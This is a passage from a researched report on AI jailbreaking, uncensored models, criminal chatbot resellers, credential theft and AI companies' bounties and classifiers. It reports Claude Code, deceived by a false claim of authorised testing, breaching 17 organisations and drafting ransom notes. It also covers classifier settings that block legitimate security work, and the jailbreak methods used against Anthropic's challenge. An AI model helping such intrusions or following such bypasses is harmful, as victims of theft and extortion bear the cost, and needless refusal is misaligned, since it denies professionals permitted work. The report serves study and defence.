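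Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a tool that automates the alteration, and makes an argument close to Hartford's. Weidmann objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and says this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann is more concerned about power, and thinks the present order will become permanent if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models. Weidmann is working to keep the tool available in case Hugging Face ever removes the altered models.

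The fear of unequal access is reasonable, since a developer's public safeguards may not apply to its own staff or its government customers. Uncensored models would reduce this inequality only slightly. An ordinary person would have a model that answers everything, but would still lack the computing power to run thousands of copies and access to any more capable model that a laboratory has kept to itself.

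### The artists who leaked Sora

Some people subvert AI systems because they object to how the maker treats people, more than to what the model refuses. On 26 November 2024, some of the roughly 300 artists OpenAI had invited to try Sora, its unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it. They built a page on Hugging Face through which anyone could use their access, and posted an open letter there to "corporate AI overlords". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, stressed that they had leaked access to the tool and not the model's code or parameters, which would have been much more damaging.

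*Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reproduces the letter. Its signatories, who included Jake Elwes and Memo Akten, complained mainly about labour and publicity. Hundreds of artists were testing the product without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, while a few could win a screening of their films. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The signatories called this "art washing", meaning that OpenAI was using their reputations to advertise Sora as a tool for artists. They said they had nothing against AI in art and recommended several open-source video generators instead.

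OpenAI cut off access after about three hours, by which time people had made 217 videos. A spokesperson told Goldman that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback, and that the company would keep supporting artists with grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that participants did have to keep certain details confidential.

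The artists lent out the Sora access that OpenAI had given them, without jailbreaking the model. This resembled LLMjacking in that OpenAI paid for use it hadn't authorised. Unlike thieves, however, the artists had obtained their access honestly, and several of them signed their names and accepted that they would lose that access. Their action was closer to civil disobedience than anything the hobbyists do.

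OpenAI's reply that participation was voluntary answers the complaint about unpaid work fairly well, since artists who disliked the terms could leave. It is less convincing as a defense of the approval rule, because a company that calls artists creative partners and then vets everything they show misleads the public about what the artists think of the product. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, thought the leak "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had originally promised to share its research. The protesters deserved applause under his view of that original mission.

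Elwes also argues from reciprocity that if artists' intellectual property isn't off limits to OpenAI, OpenAI's shouldn't be off limits to artists. This argument explains the protesters' anger better than it justifies what they did. The protest also hurt early testers who hadn't signed the letter and may have been content with the arrangement, because OpenAI blocked Sora for all the early testers.

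Sora's closure supports the artists' advice to use open tools. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the closing date for the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight video model can keep using it after its maker stops supporting it.

### Limits that protect other people and limits that protect a brand

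The simplest answer to all these critics is that a company may choose what it sells. A publisher can turn down a violent novel without censoring the novelist, who is free to try elsewhere, and OpenAI can likewise decline to write erotica. Hartford's argument from ownership supports the company. A model on Hartford's computer should perhaps do what Hartford wants, but ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI pays for, under terms its users have accepted.

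Critics can reply that "elsewhere" means little if a few companies dominate the market and all refuse the same things. That reply was strong in 2023, when open models were much weaker and had often inherited ChatGPT's refusals, but it is less so now that thousands of altered models are available. A person whom ChatGPT refuses can usually use one of these instead if they have a suitable computer and some technical confidence, though the Sora protesters acknowledged that many artists have neither. The spread of uncensored models therefore weakens the case for jailbreaking a company's service, but makes it more important to Weidmann and Hartford that governments and hosting sites leave those models alone.

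Harm to third parties is a more fundamental objection, because an adult's freedom to decide what to read doesn't include a right to decide for somebody else. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting them that the company released in November 2026, along with measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and help for police investigators. No plausible version of the autonomy argument entitles a user to remove limits of that sort. Fake images of real people raise a similar problem. When VentureBeat asked about sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, Pliny wondered whether the prompter, the developer or the model was responsible. That is a fair question, but the woman in the picture is harmed whoever is to blame.

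Dangerous information is a harder case, because most people who ask for it will never use it. Hartford is right that curiosity isn't a crime, and Weidmann compares a model to a search engine, which also returns whatever people look for. The comparison seems to fail because a search engine only returns a page, while some of the altered models Hunter describes responded to talk of building a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm. Hunter worried about the effect on an isolated person with nobody else to talk to. Punishing misuse afterwards also works less well than it does with cars, since the developer of a model running on a private laptop has no record to give the police.

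Other limits mainly protect the company. Probably no one except Microsoft would have been worse off if Bing Chat had been free to reveal its codename, Sydney. Someone who gets around such a rule may break the terms of service and may lose their account, but they have not wronged anyone outside the company. Calling this a safety violation exaggerates it and makes it harder to take the more important limits seriously.

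Many limits have mixed purposes. The ban on song lyrics in OpenAI's Operator agent protects the company from lawsuits, but it also protects songwriters. Restrictions on erotica spare a company embarrassment and may also protect minors and people who are vulnerable to unhealthy attachments. The most sensible course in such cases is to set different limits for different users, which is roughly what Altman promised. In August 2026 OpenAI began automatically moving people to a stricter version of ChatGPT if its software estimated that they were under 18 or they said they were between 13 and 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. An adult whom the software misjudges will get the teenagers' version. By September OpenAI had launched the stricter version for teenagers but had not loosened the limits for adults.

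Even a well-justified limit can work badly, as AI Dungeon's filter did. A writer who rewords a harmless request to get past such a filter is correcting a mistake, and has a good claim to be left alone. That claim is much harder to extend to a universal jailbreak, because a prompt that removes every limit works for both the novelist and the person who wants instructions for making methamphetamine. Pliny gives everybody prompts that have produced both lyrics and drug recipes.

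## The case that it is misuse, and the criminal trade behind it

Many security agencies and threat analysts judge jailbreaks like Pliny's by what people do with them. In their account, someone finds a way past a model's refusals, a seller packages it as a subscription, and buyers use it to produce scams, malware or abuse, even if the person who found the jailbreak meant well.

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gave a cautious version of this view in February 2026. Its *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* dates the first services selling jailbreak prompts on criminal forums to 2024. "Unbridled" chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT had been on sale since 2023, on forums and the messaging app Telegram, for about $100 a month. ANSSI thinks experienced groups use generative AI as one more convenient tool, for example to write deceptive text in several languages, while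 beginners use it to learn. Both can then work faster and on a larger scale.

The agency is more careful about the damage. It knew of no attack on a French target that had used AI, and it had not itself identified an AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack alone. Most of its examples come from Google, Microsoft and security companies, and its French wording marks many of them as unconfirmed. Its own investigators had several times seen websites that looked AI-generated and hosted malware or collected technical details about visitors. Building such a site doesn't necessarily involve a jailbreak, because an ordinary chatbot will make a respectable-looking website for anyone who asks.

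### The first services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the trade. The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings from the period between ChatGPT's release and October 2023. Only 25 listings, from 14 services, advertised a malicious chatbot. Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month.

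Where the researchers could identify the model behind a service, the seller usually had not built it. Some sellers passed customers' requests to a commercial model, most often one of OpenAI's, and others used an uncensored model that anyone could download. Lin and colleagues recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, some of them from free projects on public sites such as Poe. Two of the products, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, wrote malicious code that compiled and that the antivirus programs on the scanning site VirusTotal failed to flag.

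The criminal trade that Lin and colleagues documented was real but small. They call WormGPT's revenue of more than $28,000 in two months "staggering", but about 120 subscribers paying the advertised €109 a month would have been enough to produce it. The "rapid increase" in services they report between April and October 2023 is based on only 14 names.

### Reselling a commercial model

*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, reports that the market had settled around a few lasting sellers by the end of 2025. The researchers found that the usual product was still a jailbroken commercial model. Training a competitive model is very expensive, and a jailbreak lets a criminal use one that Google or OpenAI has already paid for. The seller of Xanthorox, which cost $300 a month, claimed to run an uncensored model on its own computers,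 but the researchers' analysis strongly suggested that Xanthorox was secretly sending requests to mainstream models.

Kriminal.ai, which researchers examined in August 2026, operates on the open web, and Google indexes it. The site offers a free tier and paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month, and sells dossiers on people for less than a dollar each. The top plan includes four assistants, for tracing money, writing attack code, analysing documents and constructing false identities. The seller told a criminal forum that the service was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

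ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that researchers found a list of suppliers in the code that the uncensored AI service's site sends to every visitor's browser, with xAI's Grok as the main model. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when they asked it to drop its persona. The code is better evidence, because a chatbot can be wrong about which model it runs on, or its owner can tell it to lie. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that nothing else confirmed this and that the code doesn't show how the seller got access.

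Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its answers. Enforcing them is hard because each of a reseller's suppliers sees only part of the business. The payment company, for instance, sees a cryptocurrency transfer but not what the customer bought. Kriminal.ai claimed on its dashboard to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If those figures are true, the average user had sent about eight messages, which doesn't suggest heavy use.

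SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that ThreatDown is the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes. ThreatDown's findings about the code are specific enough for another researcher to check, but it ends its article with advertising, telling readers that they have "six months to prepare" and inviting them to download a report.

A seller known as Trim turned a free jailbreak into a product. In March 2026 Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum and posted a tutorial on getting Claude Opus to write malware. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, reports that Trim openly described the post as a way to earn trust on the forum. On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that searches websites for weaknesses. A "pentest", or penetration test, is an attack that a system's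 owner has authorised. Trim had bought a Claude key from a Telegram reseller for $4, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*.

Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to the supply line that analysts describe, although Trim was a criminal supplier from the start, not a hobbyist whose work someone else exploited. The product is also less novel than it sounds, because it combines the AI models with 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim was still offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for business partners.

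Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, says Trim's use of a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5 has "enormous" significance. That seems overstated, since Anthropic publishes such prompts for its chat products and refusals come mostly from training.

### Selling an uncensored model

An AI company can close a reseller's account or block the jailbreak the reseller depends on, but sellers who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid both problems. In August 2026, a user called Optimus_Prime advertised a service called Luciferus on the Exploit forum, with this independence as its selling point. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have their own 120-billion-parameter model. The security company Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service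 was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. The chatbot supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so their test did not show whether it works. They also found that the forum advertisement and the service's website listed different prices, but could not explain why.

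A criminal with a suitable computer and some skill could do without the seller and download the main ingredient of Luciferus for free. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose makers labelled them uncensored, unfiltered or something similar, and people downloaded them more than 22 million times in one 30-day period. That figure doesn't separate criminal use from other use, and one person can download a model many times. A subscription mostly saves the buyer trouble. Ciancaglini and Sancho consider the downloadable models weaker than a good commercial one, which may be why resellers take the risk of depending on Google or xAI.

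### Stealing access

Other criminals steal access to AI systems. ANSSI reports that thieves used malware to compromise more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023, then resold them on forums. Some criminals want to use a model without paying for it, while others want to avoid having their own account banned. Microsoft has sued one group over stolen access to its AI services.

The owner's loss depends on how they pay for the model. Sysdig, which sells cloud security, estimates that LLMjacking could cost a victim $46,000 a day, or $100,000 with a more expensive model. These figures are what a thief could run up, not what victims usually pay, and Sysdig has a commercial reason to publicize them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server gets no such bill but loses electricity and computing time, so the theft may be harder to notice. Sysdig caught an attacker running a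 hacking tool on one of these servers, which its owner had connected to the internet without requiring a password.

The security company Symantec found a more ambitious version in the summer of 2026, using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent meant to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The stolen model would therefore plan the attack as well as answer questions, at its owner's expense.

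The instructions included a jailbreak because a stolen commercial model might still refuse to follow them. This illustrates the analysts' complaint, since the same text combines jailbreaking, theft and intrusion. The decoy captured what the attackers wanted, but no real model carried out the orders there. Symantec recorded more than 127,000 other outside requests during the monitoring period, mostly from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. The figure therefore measures how often outsiders try to gain access, and is little evidence of how many succeed.

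### Cheating the customers

Some sellers advertise tools they don't have. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised automatic delivery, but never got access to any of them. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, also tried to buy FraudGPT. After long negotiations on Telegram, the seller supplied a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency for a program to break through the service's own login page. Other buyers told Talos that the same seller had cheated them.

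Many imitators have used the WormGPT name, and Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that any of them is connected to the original. One imitator claims on its website to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* that in the first half of 2026, fraudsters on crime forums increasingly offered access to Claude that they didn't have.

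Other services deliver something, but much less than they advertise. In December 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University described the leaked source code of a "hacker AI". According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), the product was an open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to pretend that it had no limits. It used public articles on cybersecurity to answer questions. The sellers advertised automatic scanning and viruses that changed their own code, but neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid.

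| Service | Advertised price | What the seller claimed | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | A chatbot that writes undetectable malware | Payment brought no working access |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | An uncensored model on its own computers | Probably one or more mainstream models |
| Kriminal.ai | Free to $99 a month | Not a jailbreak of another company's model | Mainly Grok, with a jailbreak |
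| Luciferus | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, less on its website | A model of its own | Possibly Alibaba's Qwen |

A count of advertisements therefore exaggerates what criminals can buy. Rapid7, another security company, accepts that many services are "short-lived, deceptive, or opportunistic rebrands" but considers the demand real. People keep paying despite the frauds, which supports that view, although someone who pays for a tool may not commit a crime with it.

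### Four platforms with different jobs

Open Measures, which monitors fringe online communities, has tried to work out how jailbreakers find one another. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios told IT Brew, in *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, that jailbreaking used to be a niche interest but now has "its own division of labor" across platforms. People discover methods on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and develop them together on Discord. Criminals sell on Telegram, and people use X to advertise and to follow links to the other platforms.

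If Aliapoulios is right, the criminal trade develops some of its methods in Discord servers where hobbyists swap prompts. That would strongly support the argument that hobbyists supply the trade, but it would require evidence that particular methods passed from the hobbyists to the sellers. Aliapoulios also calls the part about X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". IT Brew adds that breaking a company's rules can be legal, which makes criminals harder to identify.

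The 2026 cases fit the pattern only loosely. Trim posted both the lesson and the product on one forum, and Kriminal.ai sells from an ordinary website. Telegram does appear again, as the source of Trim's $4 key and as a place where sellers offered jailbreaks for Claude models, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*.

### What criminals tell one another

Hughes and colleagues studied the trade from the customers' side. They searched a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. One of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

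Many people on the forums were curious about criminal chatbots, but most were asking for free access or speculating about the future. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used these tools to learn hacking or build something that worked. One group of developers shut down their service after complaining about the publicity. They wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. Their statement supports the claim that published jailbreaks feed the trade, but it also shows that the trade had added little to those jailbreaks.

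After early 2024, forum members talked less about models built for crime and more about jailbreaking the mainstream ones. That became frustrating too, because by the end of the year new methods were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, concluded that safeguards were making it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale. In 2026 forum members adopted Claude in large numbers, mostly for the same routine programming that legitimate companies do, and many then complained that they couldn't make money from what they had built.

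The researchers found the most use in businesses that already depended on volume: spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance fraud. Sophos found sellers on several forums offering invented models, with pictures and conversation, for deceiving lonely people, but did not test the services. In 2023 another forum user sold fake nude images of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices, because a rise could mean that safeguards were making the pictures harder to produce, though prices can also rise because demand has grown.

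This study's main weakness is that forums attract the lower end of the trade. A professional gang has no reason to explain its methods there, and Hughes and colleagues accept that their data contains little evidence about large-scale commercial fraud. They reply that people on these forums profit from selling tools and gain status by showing off, so a method that worked should have left more traces. This argument is convincing for cheap products like Luciferus, but much less so for a group that keeps its method to itself and uses it to steal.

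The evidence doesn't support the word "mainly" if it refers to the number of people involved. More than a quarter of the regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's British survey said they had tried to get round a refusal, most often to explore or for amusement. The leaked Russian service had about 200 paying customers. The analysts have a better argument if "mainly" refers to harm, because one capable offender can hurt many people.

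### One offender, seventeen organisations

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

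Claude Code then helped at almost every stage. It searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and got into the victims' networks. The offender also let it decide which data to copy, and threatened to publish the stolen files rather than lock them as ordinary ransomware does. Claude went through the stolen financial records to work out how much each organisation might pay, and wrote alarming ransom notes for each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

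Most public information about the AI's role comes from Anthropic, which wants to appear vigilant but also had to admit that its product had helped a criminal for some time before the company stopped the operation. The large sums are what the offender demanded, so they don't show how much the offender earned. Still, the public account identifies the kinds of victims and describes an actual sequence of crimes, while the advertisements for criminal chatbots do neither. The offender didn't need a criminal chatbot, because a regular commercial product and a false explanation were enough.

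A Russian-speaking fraudster known as bandcampro used Google's Gemini in a similar way. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reports that bandcampro had run a Telegram channel for supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement for five years and had about 17,000 subscribers. The fraudster had found an audience without AI, but from September 2025 used a jailbroken Gemini to write posts in the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, guess victims' passwords and help run a cryptocurrency fraud. Gemini also switched between stolen keys, so the operation involved both a jailbreak and LLMjacking.

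### Extremists

Some people jailbreak models to spread political views rather than to make money from political material, as Bandcampro did. In their International Centre for Counter-Terrorism report *Say it's only fictional*, Molas and Lopes (2024) searched dozens of far-right groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit for mentions of AI. They kept 337 relevant messages, comments and images posted between late 2023 and the summer of 2024.

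The users taught one another how to get around safeguards, much as the DAN makers had. The report's title comes from this kind of advice. They wanted racist and conspiratorial text, pictures, songs and videos, and some hoped to learn technical skills, recruit followers or raise money. They wrote in English but didn't seem to belong to any one organisation or country.

The study is good evidence that extremists share jailbreaks, but it can't show how many do, because Molas and Lopes collected only posts about AI. They also included hateful images that merely appeared to be AI-generated, some of which may not have required a jailbreak. Propaganda was the most visible purpose in the study, whereas the Islamic State supporter in NPR's report on uncensored models claimed to have researched explosives.

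## How AI companies respond to the people who break their models

Extremists, fraudsters, hobbyists and researchers send AI companies many of the same prompts, and the companies can rarely tell from the logs who sent them and why. For example, the criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organisations told it that the work was authorised security testing. Developers therefore rely heavily on whether they have given a tester permission. They welcome tests by people who sign up first, report privately and keep away from real victims, and they reserve the right to remove anyone else.

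### The case for asking first

If a company ignored repeated attacks because the attacker might be a researcher, criminals could avoid action by claiming to be researchers. Enrolled testers have known accounts, so the company can let them attack its safeguards and ask them questions afterwards. Private reporting also matters more for AI models than for ordinary software, because developers can't always repair a model quickly. Until they do, anyone can copy a universal jailbreak from a forum and use it.

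Developers also accept that they need outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them". In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, calls outside researchers an essential complement to the internal teams who build the defences. HackerOne's piece also promotes its business, but the results of the challenge support Sherrets's claim.

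This position is hard to criticize when the subject is nerve agents, but much less convincing when someone gets a chatbot to reveal its codename. The companies' general rules often cover both cases.

### Bans and patches

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from bypassing its protective measures. Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking a model to get harmful output unless the company has authorised it. Google also prohibits bypassing its safety filters, but says it may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2023 that users who break its rules may be warned, suspended or banned.

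The rules can catch people who test AI models for a living. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed warnings to users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One went to Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounties for generative AI at Mozilla and had been testing the model. OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly to monitor the model and partly for competitive advantage. Keeping a secret for competitive advantage is legitimate, but it is a poor reason to treat a tester as a danger to the public.

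Bans also work least well against criminals, the people they are most needed for. Losing an account barely affects a criminal who can buy a Claude key on Telegram for $4, as Trim did, but a researcher who works under their own name and pays for their own subscription has much more to lose.

Patches target the method instead of the person. In 2023 OpenAI changed its filters as each version of DAN appeared, so it was always reacting to prompts Reddit users had already found. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an attempt to anticipate attacks. The company writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content it allows and forbids. For example, it allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude then generates thousands of example requests and answers from the list. The developers translate some into other languages, rewrite others in the style of known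 jailbreaks, and train classifiers on the results. If somebody finds a new kind of attack, the developers can revise the list and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic tested its classifiers with 10,000 jailbreak prompts that it had generated. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%, and required 23.7% more computing power. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference small enough to be chance. An earlier prototype had refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Because the jailbreak prompts were fixed, the test didn't measure how well the classifiers stop people who change tactics after a failed attempt.

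### From excluded to paid

In April 2023, a month after Greg Brockman raised the idea, OpenAI launched a bug bounty that paid up to $20,000 but excluded jailbreaks. Its rules mentioned the DAN jailbreak. OpenAI reasoned that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time, and it asked people to report them through a feedback form, without a reward.

That reasoning described the technology accurately. It also meant that a student could earn thousands of dollars for finding a flaw in OpenAI's website, but would get only attention, not money, for getting its best model to explain how to hack a computer.

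Google and Microsoft instead based rewards on whether an attack affected anyone besides the attacker, so in effect they paid for prompt injection but not for jailbreaking. In October 2025, Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI faults, offering up to $20,000 before bonuses for attacks that made its products do something harmful to another person's account or data. It excluded jailbreaks that only produced forbidden text and asked users to report those from within the product. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants similarly excluded prompt injections that had no security effect on anyone except the person typing them.

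The test is sensible for a rude poem, which affects only the person who asked for it. It works badly for instructions on spreading a disease, because the attack stays within one person's chat but could harm people outside it. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with special bounties for the most dangerous subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Applicants needed the company's approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

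Anthropic had started earlier and already ran an invitation-only bug bounty for safety faults in its released models when it published *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* in the summer of 2024. The expansion let selected researchers attack a safeguard before its public release. Anyone else could email safety reports to Anthropic, which asked for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

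By 2025, none of the four companies paid for every jailbreak. Google and Microsoft rewarded only those that harmed another user's security, while OpenAI and Anthropic required a jailbreak to be broad and to involve a catastrophic risk. An ordinary jailbreak, such as one that produces a methamphetamine recipe, qualified for none of these rewards. Its finder could only report it, with no guarantee that anyone would read the report.

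### The open challenge of February 2025

In Anthropic's first classifier trial, 183 invited participants failed to find a universal jailbreak. On 3 February 2025 the company let anyone try. It posted eight questions about chemical weapons, which participants had to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers to answer in order. To win outright, a person had to use essentially the same method for all eight.

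An automatic grader used Claude to compare each answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and to decide whether the two shared enough detail for the answer to count as harmful. The grader sometimes refused to grade answers because Claude is trained to avoid such material. On the fourth question, it refused 10% of submissions. Most people submitted again, and Anthropic calculated that a better grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all entries.

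Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried it and failed. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, after Anthropic had added prize money on the third day.

Anthropic judged that only one of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It considered Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline, because the method gave the model parts of the answer to the last question and needed substantial changes for some others. Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana used several methods. Anthropic had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass every level by any means. It paid both prizes and also rewarded the other two, for a total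 of $55,000. The other 335 participants received nothing. Averaged over the time all participants spent, the payments came to roughly $15 an hour.

Willison had complained about the first trial's all-or-nothing standard, and the open challenge strengthened his complaint. Someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon wouldn't care whether the eight answers came from one trick or five, and by that measure the safeguards failed four times. The number of tricks does affect how far a break can spread, because a single method that works on everything is easier to pass on to people with no skill.

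Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and closed the gaps those accounts found. But a real attacker isn't limited to a week. The challenge suggests that a good classifier can hold off several hundred motivated people for days, but that some will eventually get through.

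Their methods were not exotic. Anthropic listed ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection.

### Higher rewards, narrower subjects

Anthropic has raised its top reward in each later programme. In May 2025, it invited the earlier researchers back, along with new applicants, to attack classifiers it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). When that round ended, participants moved on to testing Claude Opus 4. The standing programme that followed, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offered up to $35,000 by spring 2026.

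| Programme | Who could take part | Subject | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Selected applicants | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and similar high-risk areas | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anyone | Chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Selected applicants | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| Standing programme, spring 2026 | Accepted applicants | Biological threats | $35,000 |

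The reward increased while the subject narrowed. Accepted participants in the standing programme can attack a free copy of the latest protected model at any time without risking a ban, provided they use it only for the approved testing. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful biological questions and pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It decides what qualifies at its "sole criteria and discretion".

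Since May 2025 Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people have found on social media or forums, if they concern biological threats. This is useful because any reader of a jailbreak forum could notice such a method, though most couldn't invent one. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026) reports that the company opened another bounty, previously private, to everyone in May 2026.

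In return, participants accept strict confidentiality rules. They may reveal that they belong to the standing programme, but they need Anthropic's express permission to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has resolved it. They can't discuss the questions, the classifiers or the other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, use and publish whatever participants submit.

A company can reasonably object to publishing a method that extracts detailed information about biological weapons. An old method may work again on a later model, and even a blocked one may reveal how the classifiers work. But under coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement in software security, a researcher gives the company time to fix the flaw and then publishes. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and publication lets other people check the fix. Anthropic's terms set no date after which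 participants may speak. Pliny's group BT6, which turns down work if it can't publish the data, is unlikely to accept that, and some skilled testers therefore stay outside the scheme.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Bounties don't help much with requests that are dangerous from one person and routine from another. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network with the same techniques as a thief, and a classifier can't verify that the client authorized it. In 2026 Anthropic began selling the same underlying model in two versions, so that the decision to allow such requests would depend partly on who was asking.

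Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), the two have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable is for the public and has additional safeguards in high-risk subjects, while Mythos is for approved users. The company kept this arrangement for their November successors. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

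When Fable 5 returned to service after the government's intervention in June, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of what its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to stop. It sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Professionals do these things every day, but the classifiers should block them too.
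- Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws or analysing malware that someone else wrote, should go through, apart from occasional mistakes.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some of the third group. It sets its classifiers to stop any request that doesn't look clearly safe, and calls the mostly harmless requests this catches a "safety margin". It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin stops more disguised attacks but also blocks more people doing ordinary work.

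The company says it expects to block the second group until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors", which amounts to admitting that the public version refuses legitimate work. It invited outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable through HackerOne, but bug bounty hunting is itself on the list of activities that Fable should refuse, so many of these independent testers couldn't rely on Fable for their other work.

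Vetted access is fairer than refusing everyone, because it gives a hospital's security team a capable tool without also giving it to a ransomware gang. But it favours organisations that are already known, such as banks and large security firms, which can easily prove what they do. That would have been harder for the Melbourne lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original Arena, and it would be harder for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. Vetted access also gives thieves who already steal AI credentials a new reason to target approved organisations.

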